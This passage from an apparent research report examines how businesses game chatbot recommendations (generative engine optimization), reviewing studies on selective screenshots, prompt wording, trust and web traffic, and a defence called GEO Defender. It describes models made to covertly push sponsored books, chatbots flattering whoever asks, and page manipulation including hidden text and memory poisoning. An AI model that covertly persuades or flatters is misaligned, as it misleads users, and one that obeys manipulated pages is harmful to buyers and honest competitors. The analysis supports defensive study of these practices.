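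Some press releases imitate a chatbot's answer without quoting one. On 18 November 2025 the Seattle agency realdrseattle published *What Is the Best Plastic Surgery SEO Company?* (2025), which names the agency in its first sentence. The agency describes itself there as "widely regarded as the best" without naming anyone who holds that view. On 15 October 2026 the website Better Business Advice announced in *Best AI SEO Agency for Brand Mentions in ChatGPT (2026)* (2026) that an agency called Nicely Network had won an award. A hurried reader could mistake this for ChatGPT's verdict, but the award is for work on brand mentions in ChatGPT.

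A firm could add a "recommended by ChatGPT" badge to its website with even less work than issuing a press release, though nobody seems to have documented such a badge in detail.

### One good answer out of twenty

Suppose ChatGPT names the Denver adviser first in 10% of runs. If she asks 20 times and the answers vary independently, her chance of at least one first place is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Seven attempts give her better than even odds.

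How much a screenshot should impress a client depends on how many attempts it took to get. Suppose one adviser in ten is excellent, and ChatGPT names an excellent adviser first in 10% of runs and an ordinary one in 2%.

| Attempts | Excellent adviser gets a first place | Ordinary adviser gets a first place | Chance that an adviser with a screenshot is excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.36 |
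| 5 | 41% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 0.23 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% | 0.11 |

A client who sees the screenshot and assumes that the adviser asked the chatbot only once will put the chance that the adviser is excellent at 0.36. If the adviser asked 100 times, the chance is close to 0.10, which is the chance for an adviser picked at random.

The adviser can also vary her attempts. Asking a question in five wordings on each of four chatbots makes 20 runs. If she has a 20% chance of ranking first in half of these combinations and no chance in the rest, she has an 89% chance of at least one first place. She also finds out which wording to print in her advertisement. More attempts help her less if a chatbot keeps giving the same answer.

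Business owners already notice variation in chatbot answers. In WordAgents' *Does ChatGPT Recommend Your Business?*, Suchi Shah of Gurully says the company appears on some days and not on others, without any major change on its side. An owner who takes screenshots only on the days the company appears may not feel dishonest. A fair advertisement would give the chatbot, the date, the exact question and the count, such as "first in 2 of 20 answers", but it would be much less appealing.

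### Questions that invite praise

Users can partly select the answer they get by how they word the question. *Negative prompts have 2x impact on ChatGPT brand sentiment* (Goodwin, 2026), a November report on 900 ChatGPT answers, describes large swings in how favourably ChatGPT wrote about brands when users asked it to compare them. Negative prompts had twice the impact, apparently compared with positive ones, and answers to questions about trust were hard to shift with positive framing. If these patterns hold for advisers, "Why is she better than her rival?" should produce a more flattering quotation than "Can I trust her?", and a damaging quotation should be easier for a rival to get than a flattering one is for the adviser.

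In an Advertising Research Foundation study, ChatGPT described the same toothpaste in response to several shopping questions. Even small, fairly innocent differences in the questions' wording changed which benefits it emphasized and which caveats it included. An advertiser can accurately quote the version without the caveats.

According to Fortune (2026), the search marketing company BrightEdge analysed hundreds of millions of prompts about clothing, electronics and education, and found that Google's AI Overviews were 44% more likely than ChatGPT to display negative information about a brand. When users asked for a decision between two products, ChatGPT became more negative than AI Overviews. One would expect this, because choosing one product means rejecting the other. The chosen brand can then quote the reasons given against its competitor.

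BrightEdge's *When AI Goes Negative in Finance* says ChatGPT is 33 times more likely than Google to be negative about a financial brand when users ask whether it is good or worth it. But this figure compares shares of negative answers, with such questions accounting for 33% of ChatGPT's and 1% of Google's. These shares don't show how likely either system is to answer such a question negatively, which also depends on how often users ask such questions and how many negative answers the system gives in total.

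Random variation can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. Everything-PR's *Ask ChatGPT for Sources* (2026) reports that asking for sources changed ChatGPT's top brand in 7 of 32 shopping tests, or 22%, and its shortlist in 17. But when Busch-Geertsema and colleagues repeated identical questions, two answers to the same question had different first items 32% of the time. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little reason to attribute the seven changes to the request for sources.

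A screenshot of a chatbot's endorsement can hide how personalization shaped the answer. An adviser's location, saved notes and earlier messages can all affect the answer she gets, and she can crop the messages out. Chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking, so an adviser who mentions that she runs the practice is likely to get some flattery. A stranger's question from a new account would be a better test of what her clients see.

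### Whether people trust the recommendation

The effect of a chatbot's endorsement depends on how people react to learning that an AI produced it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomized experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants saw answers to nine questions on subjects like vaccines, inflation and gun control. Some learned that generative AI had written the text, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. They rated it on five statements, including whether it was accurate and believable, and on whether they would share it with a friend.

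On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they believed it came from AI. This suggests that a chatbot's name does not automatically add authority. Participants who had a college degree and those who often used generative AI trusted the text more than others did, so a "recommended by ChatGPT" badge might persuade a software firm's customers more than the general public.

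Citations raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants also trusted an answer more when a note showed that most users had found it helpful, a percentage Li and Aral had drawn at random between 65% and 95%. A percentage between 5% and 35% reduced trust. This is a clear case of social proof, since the figures carried no information about the answer. Highlighting passages to show the AI's confidence reduced trust whether the confidence was high or low, which may discourage companies from showing it.

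None of the nine questions asked for a recommendation of a product or professional, and people may judge a shopping tip differently from a claim about immigration. Other studies suggest that people's judgments depend heavily on the role they think the AI is playing.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found the opposite reaction to an AI label. In the study, 396 participants considered products from a company that used either an AI or a human to make sure it met moral standards. For products with little obvious moral risk, their intention to buy averaged 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. For riskier products, the averages were 4.86 and 4.48.

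People react much worse to an AI when it is selling something. Luo and colleagues (2019), cited in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), found that purchase rates fell by over 79% when customers learned that the seller was an AI. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites Farmer and Harding's (2026) finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, relative to one recommended by a human.

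These results are consistent with each other if people accept an AI more readily as a referee than as a salesperson. A chatbot endorsement in an advertisement presents the AI as a referee without showing the firm's part in producing the answer. But this is only a plausible explanation, because the studies differ in many other ways.

### Persuasion by a chatbot, with and without a label

The best evidence on disclosure comes from an experiment in which the chatbot itself promoted books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chat with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

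| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

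The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed no bias, and only 22.3% reported any even when the chatbot persuaded openly.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that is not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with effects ranging from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so labels may help somewhat. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

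Listing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. The 4.4-point gap between the chat that did only this and the search page could easily be chance. People responded instead to the argument for the book. An adviser who advertises only her rank may therefore gain less than one who quotes ChatGPT's reasons for recommending her.

Participants could also swap their book for a $1 bonus, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Most of those who had kept a book still kept it, which could mean that the chatbot had found them a book they liked, or that people dislike reversing themselves over a dollar, which is less than a poor choice of financial adviser would cost.

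Salvi and colleagues directly instructed the models to sell, as a platform can. The closest the Denver adviser could come is planting an instruction. The experiment compared a chatbot with a search page, not with an expert or other customers, so it doesn't show whether people would follow ChatGPT over a knowledgeable friend.

### What users do after a recommendation

Outside the laboratory, Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, followed people who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at users who had shown no recent interest in a brand when a chatbot mentioned it, and measured

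lift = share who act in the seven days after the answer − average share in three earlier weeks

| Action | Recommended brand | Brand mentioned neutrally | Unnamed rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searched Google for the brand | +4.3 points | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Visited the brand's own site | +2.4 points | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Opened a retailer's page for the brand | +1.0 point | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The unnamed rivals belong to the same product category as a brand that the answer recommended. If users had simply been in the mood to shop for a watch, they should have looked up those rivals more often as well, and they hardly did. (The figures for rivals come from a slightly smaller set of answers, in which the recommended brand gained 4.4, 2.7 and 0.8 points.)

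A recommendation seems to prompt some people to search for a brand. After a recommendation, 7.2% of users searched for the brand by name, compared with 2.9% in the earlier weeks.

A brand's position in the answer made little difference. Across all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 points for the brand named first, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for those named later. Being "ranked first by ChatGPT" may therefore matter little to people who read the whole answer, but people who see only the advertisement do not learn that the same sentence named two other firms.

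The study isn't randomized, so hearing about a brand from a friend could have prompted both the chatbot conversation and the search. The study also doesn't record purchases. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of tracking, and they don't disclose how many people they followed.

### How many people choose this way

Surveys suggest that many consumers already use chatbots to choose products, but such requests make up a small share of recorded conversations. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations in the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025).

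These numbers are compatible because the surveys count people and the records count conversations. If each conversation has a 2.1% chance of being about something to buy, a person who has 25 conversations has a 41% chance of having at least one about shopping. Someone who had only one, and bought nothing, can still truthfully say in a survey that she uses AI for shopping.

People also see AI recommendations without opening a chatbot. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries, AI answers appeared for 51% of health queries but only 5% of shopping queries. Google has changed a lot since then, so the difference between the two categories is more informative than the exact percentages.

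None of these figures measures how many people have picked a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser because a chatbot named one. To measure that, researchers would have to survey people about the last provider they hired and how they first heard the name.

### Referrals to online shops

Visits and sales are stronger evidence than what people say they do. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026, Marketing Science) analysed 973 online shops with combined revenue of about $20 billion between August 2024 and July 2025. Visitors who clicked a link in ChatGPT made 50,251 purchases, compared with about 164 million from other channels. A year after ChatGPT began to show such links, they supplied less than 0.2% of traffic, about 200 times less than Google's unpaid search results.

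The table covers the last six months of the data. The middle column shows each channel's revenue per visit. The last column shows the study's own estimate of the difference from ChatGPT, adjusted for shop, device and month.

| Source of the visit | Revenue per visit | Adjusted difference from ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid social media | $0.43 | −$0.72 |
| ChatGPT | $1.47 | |
| Unpaid search | $1.82 | +$1.01 |
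| Paid search | $2.09 | +$1.95 |
| Affiliate links | $3.59 | +$3.57 |

Visitors from ChatGPT were worth more than those from paid social media but less than those from every other channel. They became more likely to buy during the year, but their average order shrank, so revenue per visit rose only moderately.

Vendors have published much larger numbers, several of which Kaiser and Schulze cite. ThoughtMetric reported that 6.7% of visitors from chatbots made a purchase, compared with 3.9% from unpaid search, across 100 websites. Seer Interactive reported 15.9% against 1.8% in a case study of one site. Semrush valued a visit from a chatbot at 4.4 times one from unpaid search. A single site can have unusual customers, and vendors choose which cases to publish. Adobe, however, found that chatbot visitors bought 9% less often than visitors from other sources.

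ChatGPT referrals did better for complicated purchases. Websites in categories such as law, finance, vehicles and business services received 4.6 times as large a share of their traffic from ChatGPT as those in simple categories. Visitors from ChatGPT were also more likely to buy there than visitors from unpaid search. This result should interest the Denver adviser most, although a "purchase" can mean different things in different categories.

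The study probably understates ChatGPT's influence because it credits each sale to the last link a customer clicked. In Iannelli and Ai's data, users rarely clicked a link inside the answer and instead searched for the brand's name, so Google would get the credit for any resulting sale. Neither the study nor Iannelli and Ai's data, which don't include sales, can show how large the understatement is.

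It is also more than a year old. Shopify's orders from AI more than tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but even if ChatGPT's share of visits grew as fast, it would still be below 1%. (Kaiser is employed by Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data. The company had no role in the design or conclusions.)

### How to test the endorsement itself

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people an advertisement quoting a chatbot and measures whether it changes their choice. Li and Aral tested labels on information, Salvi and colleagues tested live conversations, and Iannelli and Ai followed people who had asked the chatbot themselves. A person who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's answer didn't ask the question, doesn't know what it was and can't ask a follow-up.

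The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Participants would choose among five invented advisers whose fees, experience and reviews vary at random. One adviser, also picked at random, would carry one of these endorsements or none.

| Endorsement on the profile | What it would help to measure |
| --- | --- |
| "ChatGPT's first choice in Denver" | The effect of the chatbot's name |
| "First choice of a Denver finance magazine" | Trust in an expert |
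| "First choice of 200 local clients" | Trust in a crowd |
| "Denver's first choice", as the adviser's own slogan | Trust in an advertiser |
| The ChatGPT endorsement with "first in 2 of 20 answers" | Whether people discount selective reporting |
| The ChatGPT endorsement with links to sources | Whether citations add trust, even if the sources are poor |

The main result would be

effect = P(chosen, with the endorsement) − P(chosen, without it)

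Without an endorsement, each adviser has a 20% chance of being chosen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,100 people per version, or 7,700 across the six versions with an endorsement and the one without.

Two existing study designs would help refine research on chatbot endorsements. *First Impressions* (2026) showed people product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries in stages, so that the influence of each could be measured separately, including when they conflicted. The same could be done with a chatbot endorsement and a bad client review. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave participants advice from a human or from GPT-5 without telling them which. Presenting the reasons for a recommendation in the same way would separate the effect of ChatGPT's prose from the effect of its name.

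Participants have nothing at stake when they choose an invented adviser, so they may be more careless, or more easily impressed, than real clients. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tied real earnings to decisions in an artificial market where human and AI experts provided services whose quality buyers find hard to judge. Researchers could use a similar market to check whether a chatbot endorsement leads people to worse advisers, since they would know which advisers were good.

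## Observed effects on the web that chatbots read

If chatbot recommendations win customers, firms have a reason to publish pages written for chatbots, and such pages should become more common. Nobody can tell from a page alone why its owner published it, so researchers have instead estimated how much of the web AI has written and which sites AI search cites. They have also begun to check whether journalists and product testers still have readers.

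### AI-written pages among the cited sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, taken from real users of AI systems. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Many of the rest were PDFs, videos or pages that had disappeared.

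The study used Pangram, a commercial detector trained on human and AI writing, to find AI-written text. It first tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts from recent models, and both classified all 400 correctly. A harder test used 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If AI wrote all of these articles, Pangram missed 31% of them and GPTZero missed 30%.

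Pangram rated 3,056 of the cited pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. That figure is probably too low, because the detector misses some AI text. A standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where f is the share of human-written pages that the detector flags by mistake and s is the share of AI-written pages it catches. If f is zero and s is 0.69, the true share is 0.16/0.69, or about 23%. An f close to zero is believable. When Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran a commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, it flagged two.

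AI-written pages' share of sources ranged from 7.3% on ChatGPT to 27.8% on Copilot. Most of these pages came from obscure websites. The 25 most-cited websites supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. One site that contributed 28 of these pages is described on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool", but when the researchers checked 200 flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped write them, they found none.

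A flagged page may still be accurate. Some flagged pages came from a US government archive of biomedical papers, where a scientist may have used a chatbot only to polish her English. The audit also didn't focus on requests for products or professionals, so the share of flagged pages could be very different for a query like "best financial adviser in Denver".

### A quarter of archived pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages of the wider web from Common Crawl, a public archive that AI companies also use to train models. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026.

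The researchers used the older snapshots to measure false alarms on real web pages. Hardly anyone published AI text before 2022, so they could treat nearly every flag on an earlier page as a mistake. The free version of Pangram, which they ran on the whole sample, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones, at a setting expected to wrongly flag 1% of standard test texts. Reporting the raw flags would have overstated how common AI text was in those years.

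After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
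| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |
| On the sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

About four-fifths of the growth came from the less central sites, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a financial planner in Argentina.

This growth does not measure manipulation, because a salon homepage that its owner asked a chatbot to tidy up counts the same as one of a company's 300 fake buyer's guides. Growth sped up as AI search spread, but the models that write the pages also improved in those years, so the timing doesn't establish the cause. Commercial sites contain far more AI text than government ones, even among pages of similar language, length and centrality (26.4% against 7.5%). Sales motives could explain the gap, and so could officials' caution about using AI. Some of the most effective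 manipulation may involve no AI text at all, such as a paid edit to Wikipedia.

A better test would compare pages on questions that buyers ask chatbots with similar pages on questions they don't ask them, before and after chatbots could read live websites. The Etsy study came closest to this, but only part of the change it found fits the timing of chatbots' access to live websites.

Together, the two studies allow a rough check on whether AI search prefers AI-written pages. The growth rate that Visokay and colleagues estimate implies that about 28% of English-only pages contained AI text in March 2026, shortly before the audit appeared. The corrected share among cited pages was about 23%. The studies define AI text differently, so the gap means little, but there is no sign of a preference. If AI search cites AI-written pages roughly in proportion to their share of the web, their share of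 its sources will rise as their share of the web does.

### Fewer sources, or different ones

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran identical queries on Google in 2024 and 2025 and compared the AI answers with the ordinary results. The AI answers linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to little-visited ones. They were also less varied in content and relied more on sources that a media-rating organization scores as low in credibility. In the seven countries with data for both years, the share of shopping queries that returned an AI answer more than tripled from 5% in 2024.

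By contrast, Kirsten and colleagues found that AI search often cites less-known websites than Google's ordinary results do, according to The Decoder. Ibrahim and Zaki similarly found in their audit that web search moved recommendations towards smaller advisory firms.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' data, 59% of the cited websites appeared only once, which looks diverse, but 25 of the 7,675 websites received almost a quarter of the citations. Results also depend on the system, and Aral and colleagues studied only Google. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that the most visible sources in Baidu's Chinese-language answers were mainly Baidu's own sites, so many links in an answer can lead to sites with the same owner. For news, Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated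 than other forms of access*, finds that references are far more concentrated than any route to news he had analysed with 2017 data.

An answer drawn from diverse websites can still be narrow. Kirsten and colleagues found that, for questions with several possible meanings, ordinary search results covered 60% of the possible subtopics, AI Overviews 51%, and one version of GPT with a search tool 47%.

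None of these measures counts independent authors, the figure that matters most for manipulation. If ten company blogs repeat one agency's sentence about a hot tub, each study would record ten sources. Concentration of citations can both hinder and help a manipulator, because obscure sites are easy to publish on but rarely cited twice, while an edit that survives on Wikipedia could affect a great many answers.

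### Who still pays for testing

Independent reviewers need readers to cover the cost of buying and testing products. The best evidence that AI answers take readers away is *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a preliminary report on a randomized experiment. The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and closed the gap they left on the page, so that few people noticed.

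Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw them clicked 0.38 ordinary links on average, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, a drop of 38%. Averaged over all searches, the loss is

0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.10

or one visit for every ten searches. Clicks on advertisements didn't change. Nor did people's satisfaction with their searches, which makes the lost visits harder to justify as the price of a better service.

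The effect on a single publisher can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions before and after Google launched Overviews in the United States. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so many of its readers never saw an Overview.

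*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities, which Google's summaries may cite, with adult ones, which they may not. Daily comments in the ordinary communities at first rose by 12% relative to the adult ones, mainly in discussions of opinions, advice and personal experience. Companies would also want to seed these discussions, and counting comments doesn't distinguish customers from marketers. The gain in these discussions largely vanished after Google introduced AI Mode, in which users can ask questions about the summary.

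The evidence for publishers in general consists only of trends, which have many causes. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that, over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because readers arrived by other routes. Chartbeat groups publishers by size, which puts small-town newspapers in the same group as small national hobby sites, so the effect on local news remains unclear.

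Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* that visits to top US news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The presidential election in November 2024 exaggerates the drop. Managers fear losing another 43% of search visits over three years, according to the University of Oxford's summary of a Reuters Institute report.

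Evidence on product reviewers is even more limited. RTINGS.com, which tests electronics and other products, now reserves its full test results for paying members. It explains in *Revamping Our Membership Program* that fewer people now click through from Google. Growtika, a search marketing agency, estimates that monthly search visits to the personal finance site NerdWallet fell from 25 million to 6.8 million, but says it can't prove why.

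The RTINGS decision suggests how AI answers could get worse even if nobody plants misleading content. AI search can't use test results it can't access, but it can use the lists in which manufacturers rank themselves, which no manufacturer would put behind a paywall. McKay and Spina (2026) make a similar argument about websites that block AI crawlers. News publishers that blocked them lost traffic, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). Nobody seems to have checked whether chatbots' product advice gets worse after a tester closes its pages, though it would be easy to ask the same questions before and after.

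### The case for governing GEO

Wen and colleagues' position paper argues that GEO needs its own governance because it creates risks that work on accuracy won't remove.

One risk is concentration. If many people consult a few systems and each system reads a handful of pages, a small change in retrieval could redirect a whole market at once. As evidence, they offer their test of reworded questions on seven models, in which they measured how much the cited websites changed:

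distance = 1 − (websites cited both times / websites cited at least once)

The average distance was 0.13 on GPT-4o, 0.69 on GPT-5.4 and 0.87 on Gemini 3 Flash. The test did not repeat identical questions for comparison. Schulte and colleagues' results on other systems imply that doing so would give a distance of 0.57 to 0.68. Rewording may therefore have added little to the variation that occurs anyway on most of the seven models.

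If two people who ask the same question get different sources, a firm that appears in one answer hasn't captured the market. Concentration is a more convincing worry when the platform changes its rules or when the manipulated page appears in many answers.

The lack of disclosure is the stronger part of Wen and colleagues' case. US rules require labels on paid advertisements, but a chatbot can use a promotional blog post as evidence in its answer with no label. Firms that hide their promotion then do better than firms that advertise openly, which pushes the open firms to hide theirs too. Wen and colleagues point to the links Microsoft found and to a Chinese incident, recorded by the OECD, in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products. Such cases show that the practice exists but are little help in estimating how common it is.

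They also criticize academic research for mostly studying pages that the model has already received, while the industry works on live systems and adjusts its campaigns month by month. The field experiments by Liu, Guerra and their colleagues have since filled part of this gap. Cost is not a major obstacle to filling the rest, since 30,000 questions answered by GPT-5.4 come to $975 in their price estimates.

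The strongest objection to Wen and colleagues concerns their proposed remedy, a label on answers that rely on commercially connected pages. Critics object that such labels will sometimes be wrong and will make readers distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues answer that platforms should apply labels only on clear signs, such as tracking codes in affiliate links or a sponsorship tag in a page's code. But a blogger who conceals the Denver adviser's payment won't add a sponsorship tag. Only a blogger who disclosed the payment would be labeled, which rewards the concealment they want to discourage. This objection doesn't refute their diagnosis, but the remedy requires someone who can find out about the payment.

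### Harms shown and harms inferred

| Who is affected | Shown | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Misleading pages make models recommend unsuitable products in laboratory tests; live chatbots have repeated invented rankings | People hire worse advisers or buy worse products because of a planted page |
| Honest competitors | In experiments, an optimized page takes recommendations away from others | Real firms lose sales this way |
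| Named individuals | Isolated reports, such as the executive whose ChatGPT profile drew on one hostile publication | People lose clients or jobs |
| Publishers | AI summaries reduce clicks in a randomized experiment | Reviewers test less, and AI answers get worse |

The best-established harm is the loss of clicks, which results from how Google presents its answers and requires no manipulation. The closest thing to a documented loss by a competitor is Codesmith's, which may have had other causes. Harm to users is the least documented, because a researcher would have to follow people who acted on a manipulated recommendation and find out what happened to them.

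### Compared with search spam and fake reviews

"Best" lists of untested products are older than AI answers. In 2024 a writer for Nieman Lab looked on Google for HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers, and found it in 60th place, far below Forbes, People and Better Homes & Gardens. Publications like these often recommend products they haven't tested, because they earn a commission when readers buy. According to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet — and Now the AI Era*, such lists have drawn readers away from real testers for years, so some of the reviewers' current trouble would exist without chatbots.

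Fake reviews also resemble seeding, since both create the appearance of independent approval. But shoppers can compare a fake review with the others on a shop's page, and the shop can check whether the reviewer bought the product. A planted blog post has no purchase record to check, and AI search blends it with its other sources. Fake reviews still matter when people use chatbots, since the models in Gillani and Baig's experiment relied heavily on doctors' star ratings.

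The main change from Google search to chatbots is that readers and rivals can see less. Someone who finds Shopify's list through Google sees Shopify's name before clicking, but a ChatGPT user may never see it. A firm could also track its fall in Google's results from day to day, whereas chatbot answers vary so much that it may not notice a rival's campaign.

Hidden text is an old trick, but it used to affect only a page's ranking. Stored-memory poisoning has no close precedent in search spam or fake reviews.

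## Tests of technical defences

The Denver adviser could rewrite her website with accurate fees, correct qualifications and a clear layout, choosing each change because chatbots tend to cite pages like that. Neither a fact-checker nor a filter for hidden instructions would flag the page. The statistics, references and orderly headings that help such a page are also common on good pages, so a filter that penalizes them will penalize good pages too.

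Filters for odd text do no better. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tested one based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word, which is higher for garbled strings than for fluent prose. They chose a cut-off that only 1% of a sample of honest pages exceeded. In the main test, the filter flagged 15 of 616 pages rewritten with GEO methods (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest pages (4.5%), so a flagged page was less likely to be manipulated than an unflagged one.

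### GEO Defender

Li and colleagues built GEO Defender, a defence that first changes which pages reach the model and then changes how the model uses them.

The first stage starts from a small open reranker that scores pages for relevance. The researchers leave it unchanged and train a small add-on to correct its scores. Each training example has a question and three pages: an honest page, a version of that page rewritten with a GEO method, and a second honest page that also answers the question. The add-on learns to score both honest pages above the rewritten one. Comparing the rewritten page with the second honest page discourages the add-on from learning only the quirks of before-and-after pairs.

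To express this as a formula, they convert the scores of all candidate pages into shares that add up to 1. The correction for page d is

r(q, d) = log (share of d with the add-on / share of d without it)

A page whose share falls from 0.20 to 0.10 has a correction of log 0.5, or −0.69. For each comparison between a page w that should win and a page l that should lose, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[r(q, w) − r(q, l)])

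where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss shrinks as the add-on promotes the honest page relative to the rewritten one. Because the formula counts only changes from the old reranker, the add-on doesn't have to learn relevance from scratch. The full objective adds a penalty for treating the two honest pages differently:

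total = 1.1 × loss(original beats rewritten) + 0.9 × loss(second honest page beats rewritten) + 0.15 × (r(q, original) − r(q, second honest page))²

In the second stage, the answering model receives the five highest-ranked pages and written rules for using sources. To produce the rules, the researchers had the model answer the training questions and, in most cases, record whether it trusted each page, kept it only as a fallback or rejected it. An analysing model then compared good runs with bad ones, which either relied on the rewritten page or rejected useful honest pages, and added, refined, merged or removed rules accordingly. Some rules describe warning signs, and others protect honest pages that look suspicious. The method does not require retraining the answering model, so a search company could use it with a model it rents from someone else.

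The training set had only 36 examples, made from 12 questions and three GEO methods. The test used 88 other questions and seven methods. Each test case had ten candidate pages, one of which was rewritten. The table averages the results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Defence | Answers that cite the rewritten page | Citations of honest pages, relative to a run without rewriting |
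| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| General warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

GEO Defender kept the attack success rate below 8% on every model. The general warning had its largest effect on GPT-5.5, but partly because it made the model cite less overall, with honest citations falling to 71.67% of their normal number. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the attack success rate from 45.45% to 10.06%, the written rules alone cut it to 10.39%, and both together cut it to 5.03%.

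The 94.12% is a ratio of the number of honest pages cited with rewriting to the number cited without it, so it doesn't show that the models cited the same pages in both runs. Two models raised the average by citing more honest pages with rewriting than without, while the other three stayed near 87%. When GPT-5.5 compared the defended answers with those from the run without rewriting, it found almost no difference in quality on average.

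Four of the seven GEO methods were not used in training. Against two of them, including Aggarwal and colleagues' original rewrites, the defence worked about as well as against the methods used in training. Against the other two, results varied more between models, but the protection was still substantial. Rules written for one model also worked on the others, with attack success between 4.06% and 9.09%. This suggests that different GEO methods leave similar traces.

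Li and colleagues count any citation of the rewritten page as a successful attack, even though the page keeps the original's facts and the model might have cited the original anyway. Their figures give a rough estimate of how often it would have done so. Without a defence, the average answer cited the rewritten page 0.50 times, and honest pages lost 12.2% of their citations. If the total number of citations stayed the same, honest pages must have had about 4.1 citations per answer (0.50/0.122) before the rewriting. With ten candidates, the average page would then have been cited in about 41% of answers.

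On that estimate, rewriting raised a typical page's chance of a citation by about nine percentage points, and GEO Defender then cut that chance to 6%. The defence does far more than cancel an unfair advantage, because it nearly eliminates citations of a page whose facts haven't changed. That penalty may be reasonable for a manipulator, but an honest salon owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up her homepage may produce a similar page. The test doesn't include such pages as a separate group.

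### Looking for persuasion

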